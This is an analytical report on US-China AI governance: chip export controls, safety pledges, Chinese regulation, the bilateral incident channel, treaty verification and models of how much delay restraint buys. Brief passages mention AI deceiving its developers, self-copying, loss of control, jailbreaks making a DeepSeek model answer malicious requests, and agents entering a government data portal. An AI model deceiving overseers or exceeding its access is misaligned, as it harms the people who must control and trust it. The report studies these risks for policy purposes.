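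Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls began. The H200 episode supports this. When Washington offered China better chips, Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own manufacturers, so relaxing the controls might not stop the drive for self-sufficiency. But Chinese laboratories had kept choosing Nvidia chips where they could, even at very high prices, and the rental rule gives them a much stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work.

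The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and claimed that the new rule went against understandings between the two countries' leaders. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the two governments' first dialogue on AI safety, which they were about to hold. Two days later, Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes. The rule had not ended the talks, but the friendly meeting is poor evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its laboratories.

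Anthropic believes that talks on safety are most promising when the United States has a large lead, because it then has more influence. Whether a lead helps depends on what China is asked to accept. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would benefit both countries, whoever was ahead. But Chinese officials might see a limit on the pace of development as a way to keep their country permanently behind, especially if Washington also kept its chip controls. They would have more reason to agree if accepting the limit brought them more chips.

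The US government has made no such offer. BIS will consider applications under the rental rule case by case, but it has not said what would count in an applicant's favour. The conditions reported for H200 licences cover the number of chips, their testing and who may use them. None concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains, so a Chinese laboratory could meet every condition and then publish a dangerous model without testing it.

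A shortage of chips might make a laboratory less careful, because safety tests take computing power that it could otherwise use for training or for serving paying customers. BIS could try to change this by making safety tests a condition of a licence. The laboratory would then have a reason to run them, but only while it needed American chips.

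## Chinese developers under voluntary pledges and under Chinese law

The Chinese government can order a Chinese laboratory to test its models and can close its service if it refuses, while the US government can make it harder for the laboratory to get chips. Chinese developers have also signed voluntary safety pledges. Zhipu, for example, promised in 2024 to publish a plan for managing the most severe risks of its models, but published it more than a year late. Chinese law, by contrast, required Zhipu to register its chatbot with the government before opening it to the Chinese public.

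### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, signed later, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among them.

Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promises.

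A month after the deadline, METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. The list included 12 of the 17 signatories from other countries but none of the three from China. France's Mistral AI was also missing, and xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but took six to complete.

Zhipu's framework, written with Concordia AI, came out in 2026. By the end of 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing comparable, though 01.AI had stopped training very large models and so had less to report.

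The pledge requires more than publishing a framework, and Western signatories have had trouble meeting its other terms. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published any safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided to make any pause depend on its lead over competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't control. The Western companies were clearly better at publishing, but no signatory is known to have abandoned a frontier model because it crossed a threshold.

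### The Chinese industry's own pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed association of companies and research institutes, released its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu. The pledge covered several leading developers that the Seoul commitments did not.

The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them as a malicious user would, protect data and computer systems, tell the public more about their models' limits, and support research on the safety of advanced AI. In July 2025, the alliance added language on frontier risks and international cooperation. But the pledge doesn't commit companies to setting risk thresholds or to stopping work on a model that exceeds them, so a signatory can release a dangerous model without breaking the pledge.

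DeepSeek published some of its safety testing of R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as GPT-4o's, and much better when a separate filter screened the conversation. People who download the weights have to supply that filter themselves. The results were useful to researchers but came too late to affect the release.

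### What a company must do before launching a service

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

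A 2024 technical standard set out how companies should prepare for registration. It called for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Companies also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those it was asked.

The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. None concerns weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over an AI system. The standard advised companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but included no tests for these dangers.

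The same standard required companies building a public service on someone else's foundation model to use a registered model. A Chinese firm therefore couldn't build a public chatbot on an American open-weight model unless that model was registered. The rule resembles the EU's approach of placing duties on the company that sells the final product, and it works because that company needs access to the domestic market.

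The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without registering it, and a company that serves only foreign customers is also exempt. Because the rules concern services, they do not require developers to get permission before publishing weights. Moonshot must follow the rules when it runs a chatbot in China, but they would not have stopped it from publishing K3 for the rest of the world.

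The rules have had a visible effect within their scope. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But a DeepSeek model answered almost all malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks. Chinese companies evidently can change their models to satisfy a regulator, and the regulator has so far focused mainly on forbidden content.

### Rules on catastrophic risk

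Chinese officials do talk about more serious dangers. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian in June 2026 that people could not ignore the growing risk of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Legal duties to address this risk have been slower to appear.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Under its new AI article, the state will support AI research and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The law is binding, but the AI article sets no test that a developer must pass.

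The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards body first published in 2024, deals with catastrophic risk more directly. The 2025 version warned that AI could give people knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that criminals could adapt open-source models. The latest version, released on 14 September 2026, adds that AI tends towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction may exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

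| Chinese measure | Binding? | Does it address catastrophic risk? | Does it restrict publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and registration | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Sets no specific tests for it | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Only through a general commitment by the state to monitor AI risks | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Yes, including loss of control | No, though it warns of misuse |
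| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet passed | Not yet known | Not yet known |

China's first restriction on publishing weights may come from export law. The draft controls from October would apply only to very large models, including those of K3's size but not DeepSeek-V3, which has about a third of the parameters needed to qualify. Size is a crude measure of danger, and developers could respond by making smaller models more capable.

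China's government included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. In May 2026 it confirmed that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. Such a law could require Moonshot or DeepSeek to test models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them, a requirement no American or European regulator can enforce inside China. Beijing's willingness to do that depends partly on how it views the case for slowing down.

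### Chinese reactions to the pacing proposal

Amodei published his first pacing essay on a Saturday, and the Chinese government responded the following Monday. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development.

In an editorial that day, the state-owned China Daily described the support from Altman and Musk as a coordinated attempt to preserve American dominance. It compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it argued. It also supported talks between the two governments on dangers that neither could manage alone.

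Other state media expanded on the accusation. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), the Beijing researcher Zhang Xiaorong argued that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for others. The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic was still buying enormous amounts of computing power, including through a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda.

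Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). He was partly wrong, since Anthropic later delayed a training run, but the delay was too short to reassure Chinese competitors much.

Much in Amodei's own text supports the objection that the proposal seeks advantage. He asked China to accept limits eventually, while asking Washington to tighten chip controls and preserve the American lead. Chinese developers would give up the chance to catch up, under rules they had no part in writing.

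However, an advantage for American companies doesn't show that the danger is invented. China's own governance framework described recursive self-improvement as a serious concern on the day China Daily's editorial appeared. Three Chinese firms have also joined the Seoul commitments, which were written mainly by others. But those commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and didn't come with a demand for tighter chip controls.

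### The scientists in Hong Kong

In December, days after Amodei's and Altman's second round of essays, leading Chinese scientists discussed the proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised it with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The Chinese speakers' positions differed, although headlines described them as rejecting a slowdown.

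Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, came closest to outright rejection. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back the whole field over a single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that might go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, which could include some of the self-improving systems that worry Amodei.

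Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected mainly to letting powerful people with a vested interest set the pace. He wanted evidence and market forces to set it. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Most of the American state laws already require this, so on this point he was closer to American legislators than to opponents of regulation.

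Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion and leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, said recursive self-improvement had already begun. He preferred continued attention to models' behaviour to a general slowdown. But he warned that the companies building the strongest models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits set for it. That would be a problem for both Gao's targeted restrictions and American proposals based on capability thresholds, because they require someone to recognise a dangerous system in time.

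Still, the panellists saw room for the two governments to cooperate on safety. Gong suggested starting with the incident channel that Trump and Xi had announced in September, by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed in principle to hold talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place between 20 and 23 September, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which cites China's commerce ministry.

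At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Trump claimed that Xi liked his new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

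Neither text limits what a company may train or release, and neither defines an incident. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if an American laboratory's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The scenario is plausible because OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government data portal.

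On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

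When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to always involve a human in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but it does not concern commercial developers, and Bessent described no way to check it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found that the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

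It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but the South China Morning Post found no sign that Bessent and He had held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was uncertain in December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

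### What the channel needs to work

According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks the United States and China first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work.

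The United States has only part of such a system, because developers report incidents under state laws to state officials, who don't run the channel to Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major security incidents within hours. Those rules cover network failures and attacks in general, so they might not apply to an AI system that deceived its developers without damaging a network.

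The experts VOA consulted also had different incidents in mind. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included unexpected behaviour during AI research. Such behaviour may be a useful early warning, but it is also commercially and militarily sensitive because a government that reports it reveals something about what its laboratories can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected this information.

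### Verifying a binding agreement

Before a treaty could limit AI development, each government would need the power to bind its own laboratories. The United States would probably need a new federal law, since Washington can't enforce a treaty limit through the White House Accord. China would need rules that also cover models not offered to the public, because the Interim Measures exempt them. Each side would then want proof that the other was enforcing its rules.

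A cap on training compute would be the easiest limit to check. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100 chips, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts including servers and cooling. Satellites can find a data centre that large, much as American and Soviet officials used them to count missile silos. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

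The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 for telling the difference. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a log of its training run. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the run to confirm that it had produced those weights. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declared 2 million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them, or 1.45%, for a forbidden run. The chance that a random sample of 200 chips would include at least one of the 29,000 is

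1 − (1 − 0.0145)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This works only if the country has declared all its chips and can't tamper with the records. Inspectors would therefore need to trace advanced chips, including Huawei's, from the factory onwards. Nvidia chips smuggled into China would be especially hard to find. Chinese officials might also distrust any monitoring device built into an American chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any.

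A compute cap would also miss dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay under it. To catch those, the two countries would have to test each other's models for dangerous capabilities. They can already do this when the weights are published, as American officials have done with Chinese models. Testing unpublished models would be much harder, because a laboratory would have to give foreign testers access to some of its most valuable secrets. Testers from a third country or an international body might be more acceptable if they could run the tests without taking the weights away.

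The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors would need to know how much of a laboratory's research its models were doing, and whether researchers were using a new model to build the next one. Much of that work is writing code and running small experiments, which need far fewer chips than a full training run. Embedded evaluators might notice it, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to let them into laboratories they consider vital to national security. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

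## How much delay restraint buys when some developers stay outside

Without a treaty, American developers that slow down have to expect Chinese developers to catch up. How much time they gain depends mainly on how many months they are ahead of the best outsider. Estimates of that lead run from a few weeks to more than a year, partly because people measure it in different ways.

### Measuring the lead

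Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

This was a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong,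 suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

China's lag and the open-weight lag are slightly different measures, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is consistent with both.

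All these estimates are based on models' release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this range on two comparisons. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

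In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again.

Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models when UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking, though some people think America's lead has almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 came out only 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it in a ranking based on users' preferences. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, China Daily's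 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage doesn't measure how many months of work separate two models.

By late November some observers expected the gap to grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and measures against distillation. Six months is therefore a reasonable round number for an illustration, though the true lead could be several months shorter or longer and varies by skill.

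### A simple calculation

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It measures capability in months of progress at the frontier's normal speed.

Suppose the developers who hold back, the members, lead by L months and slow down from speed 1 to speed s. At s = 0.5 they make half a month of progress each month. Outsiders copy a share d of their progress from the members and make the rest themselves at speed r. Their total speed is therefore ds + (1 − d)r, and each month they gain on the members by

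ds + (1 − d)r − s = (1 − d)(r − s).

They catch up after

T = L / ((1 − d)(r − s)) months.

At normal speed the members would have made T months of progress in that time. They have made only sT, so they have delayed the frontier by (1 − s)T months. If r is no greater than s, the outsiders never catch up.

| Illustration | L | s | r | d | Outsiders catch up after | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
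| Members work at half speed | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Members work at three-quarters speed | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 24 months | 6 months |
| Outsiders copy half their progress | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Outsiders are slower | 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Outsiders speed up | 6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 8 months | 4 months |
| A domestic rival stays out | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 months | 1 month |

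If outsiders copy nothing and work at full speed, the delay equals the members' lead, however much the members slow down. With a six-month lead, members could spread the six months of delay over one year by working at half speed, or over two years by working at three-quarters speed. Amodei accepts this limit in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

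Amodei also hoped that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, American companies could gain at most about a year if Chinese developers copied nothing from them. They could gain the full one to two years only if about half of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying, or if a chip shortage greatly slowed those developers.

The last row of the table shows what a law can add to a pact. American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a laboratory that is one month behind refuses to join, the members can delay by only a month before it overtakes them, even if Chinese developers are six months behind. A law that covers that laboratory makes the Chinese developers the nearest outsiders and raises the possible delay from one month to six.

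### Dangerous models that outsiders publish

Delaying frontier development helps most against dangers from the most advanced models, such as a laboratory losing control of a system that is building its own successor. It helps much less against misuse of open-weight models, because criminals can wait for a developer not bound by the delay to publish one that is good enough.

Suppose the members are three months from building a model that can carry out a certain kind of attack, and an outsider is nine months from publishing one. If the members work at half speed, they will take six months instead of three. The outsider will still publish in nine months if it copies nothing from them.

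Security teams would then have less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models, and in this example the slowdown cuts that time from six months to three. Members could avoid the loss by continuing to train new models but giving them only to defenders at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But they would still face the dangers of building and using those models internally.

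If half of the outsider's progress comes from copying members, their slowdown also slows the outsider to three-quarters speed. It then publishes after 12 months instead of nine, and defenders keep their six months. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the outsider can keep copying the stronger models that members have already released.

The date when an outside developer reaches a given capability matters because models well behind the frontier can already do harm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sometimes publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A slowdown by American companies would not have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 was already public.

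### Leakage

Holding back can also make outsiders faster. Climate economists call a similar effect leakage. If one country taxes carbon, some factories move to countries that don't, and emissions there rise. When AI companies hold back, they may lose customers, investors and engineers to developers that don't. In the table row where outsiders speed up by a quarter, members with a six-month lead gain only four months of delay.

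Chinese developers could gain substantially from a small shift of customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks. If 2% of the American companies' revenue moved to those six, their revenue would rise by about a fifth.

But Chinese developers are already short of the chips they would need to serve the new customers. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American labs money, but it doesn't expect all of that money to go to China.

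Engineers are also less likely to move to China than the idea of leakage suggests. Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and their researchers have less computing power for experiments. But many researchers choose American laboratories to work at the frontier, and a long slowdown would weaken that attraction.

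Leakage within the United States is probably a bigger problem for a pact. An engineer who wants to train a larger model can leave Anthropic for a rival in the same city, and a business can switch from one American model to another in an afternoon. A law that applies to every frontier developer would prevent most of this leakage.

The design of the rule can also reduce leakage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The companies could keep selling their existing models, so they would lose less revenue to outsiders than if they had to leave their chips idle.

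### Where the calculation is weak

The calculation treats every month of progress as equal, but AI may improve faster as it takes over more of the research, which could make a lead of the same number of months much more valuable. The length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. At that rate, models from a developer six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would limit them to tasks an eighth as long.

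The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, when AI systems are close to automating AI research, because mistakes are more dangerous then and the systems can help more with safety. A company that used up its lead by slowing down in 2026 might have none left by then.

Part of the delay in the table could also disappear once the restraint ends. Members will still have their chips and staff, and researchers will have had new ideas in the meantime, so members could progress unusually fast. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of unused computing power could lead to very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed.

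The calculation also assumes that the members are willing to lose their whole lead. A government that insisted on staying three months ahead could use only three months of a six-month lead, which would halve the delay. In an example Amodei once gave ChinaTalk, the United States is two years ahead and might spend six months of that making its systems safe, which would leave it 18 months ahead.

Finally, outsiders may change their plans. The Chinese government might also slow its laboratories down because it worries about losing control of AI, or it might see an opportunity and give them more money and chips. The calculation keeps r fixed, so it covers neither response.

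### When companies or countries stay in an agreement

So far, the members have held back until someone caught up with them, but each may also be tempted to leave. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He argued that because no world government can force countries to take part, a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

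In a made-up example with six AI companies, each company that holds back makes every company, including itself, safer by an amount worth 1, but loses 2.5 by doing so. If all six hold back, each has a net gain of 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If one company leaves and the other five still hold back, it gains 5 and loses nothing, so it does better outside.

A pact of three is stable. Each member gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by staying, so they would leave too, and the first company would lose its 0.5. None of the three outsiders wants to join, because each already gets 3 without joining and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 as a member.

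If each company lost 5.5 by holding back, restraint would be worthwhile only if all six took part, and none would leave. But each would gain only 0.5 overall. In Barrett's models too, an agreement can keep many members when it achieves little more than they would have achieved separately, but not when full cooperation would bring large gains.

The White House Accord fits this pattern, since six companies signed it and it required little of them. An agreement to slow down would require much more. It would also be less stable than a climate treaty in one respect. A country that stays out of a climate treaty benefits from the cleaner air that other countries' efforts produce, but an AI company that stays out of a slowdown may also take the members' customers and overtake them.

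*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, examined how penalties could change the result. In his model of 15 world regions, no stable group cut emissions much without penalties. He then let members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. When the agreement set a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to get most regions to join. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region, so a more demanding agreement needs a larger penalty for staying out.

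In the example with six companies, any penalty above 1.5 would keep all six in, because a company that left would get 5 minus the penalty, which is less than the 3.5 it gets by staying.

Among AI companies, the equivalent of Nordhaus's tariff would be a joint refusal to deal with a holdout. Antitrust law largely rules that out, so the government would have to penalize domestic holdouts itself, for example with fines much larger than current state laws allow.

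Nordhaus's tariff gives countries a reason to join because it ends when they do. The closest equivalent for a foreign developer is restricted access to American chips and customers. But American chip licences don't depend on safety, so the controls give a Chinese laboratory no reason to join a pact.

Penalties also cost the countries that impose them. Nordhaus's tariff at least brings in revenue, whereas chip controls cost American companies sales.

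### Whether America can slow down alone

Several writers think the United States could slow down without an agreement with China. In *America First*, mtslive sees a tension between the common claims that Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models and that they will overtake American laboratories if those slow down. If Chinese laboratories do depend on copying, slowing American models might slow everyone, though mtslive admits this is speculation without much evidence.

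According to ChinaTalk, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover half of it through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks they gain somewhat more than that from following the leaders, because they can also hear about new techniques, steal secrets, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

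This estimate is similar to the AI Futures Project's. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. In the calculation above, Chinese developers would take a year to close a six-month lead after a halt if half their progress came from copying.

Losing half the lead to distillation corresponds to d = 0.5 only if copying always recovers the same share of the lead. Copying may instead recover a fixed number of months. In that case, Chinese developers could catch up once the frontier had been delayed by about six and a half months, though they would need about another six and a half months to pull ahead on their own.

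Others think American models matter less to Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) says that training on an American model's answers gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. If so, d is small and a slowdown would gain little more time than the lead itself. Amodei seemed to share this worry in his ChinaTalk interview, where he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct".

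Past data can't settle the disagreement, because a Chinese laboratory that copies half its progress and one that copies nothing can both stay seven months behind while American companies develop AI at full speed. The difference would show only if the American companies slowed down.

Indirect evidence gives some support to the view that copying matters. If Chinese laboratories copied little, they would have to be remarkably efficient to stay so close with a sixteenth of the computing power. Chinese researchers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American laboratories can adopt those too and run many more experiments. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved further ahead.

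American laboratories could also wait an extra six months before releasing each model, so that Chinese developers would have to wait just as long for something new to copy. ChinaTalk suggests this might preserve the American lead or even increase it. But the laboratories would go on improving their models internally, so the delay would do little about the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

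In the calculation, ending distillation wouldn't allow a longer delay. With a lead of six and a half months and half of Chinese progress copied, the possible delay is 6.5 ÷ 0.5 = 13 months. Without copying, the lead would gradually grow to 13 months, and the possible delay would again be 13 months. Ending distillation would still be useful, because Chinese laboratories would take longer to publish dangerous capabilities. But it isn't a reason to postpone a slowdown, as many people in Washington want to do while stricter measures against distillation increase the lead. Chip controls are different, since they could slow Chinese developers' own work.

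Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. People also worry about China's electricity, engineers and data, though Qian argues that none of these would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A government that thinks this way will raise the minimum lead it wants to keep whenever its lead grows, so it will never have months to spare for a slowdown.

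The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is reversible. The US government could watch Chinese models and let American companies speed up again if China came close. The companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. At present, a foreign government might steal a very advanced model soon after an American company built it, which would erase the American lead. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead in the end.

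The United States could probably slow AI development alone for several months, and perhaps for a year. It would need a law, because a single American holdout could end a voluntary slowdown much sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules can delay AI development by at most about a year, whereas an agreement with China could delay it by years or even decades. The group would still start with domestic rules, partly because the experience would help set up an international system if China later agreed to one.
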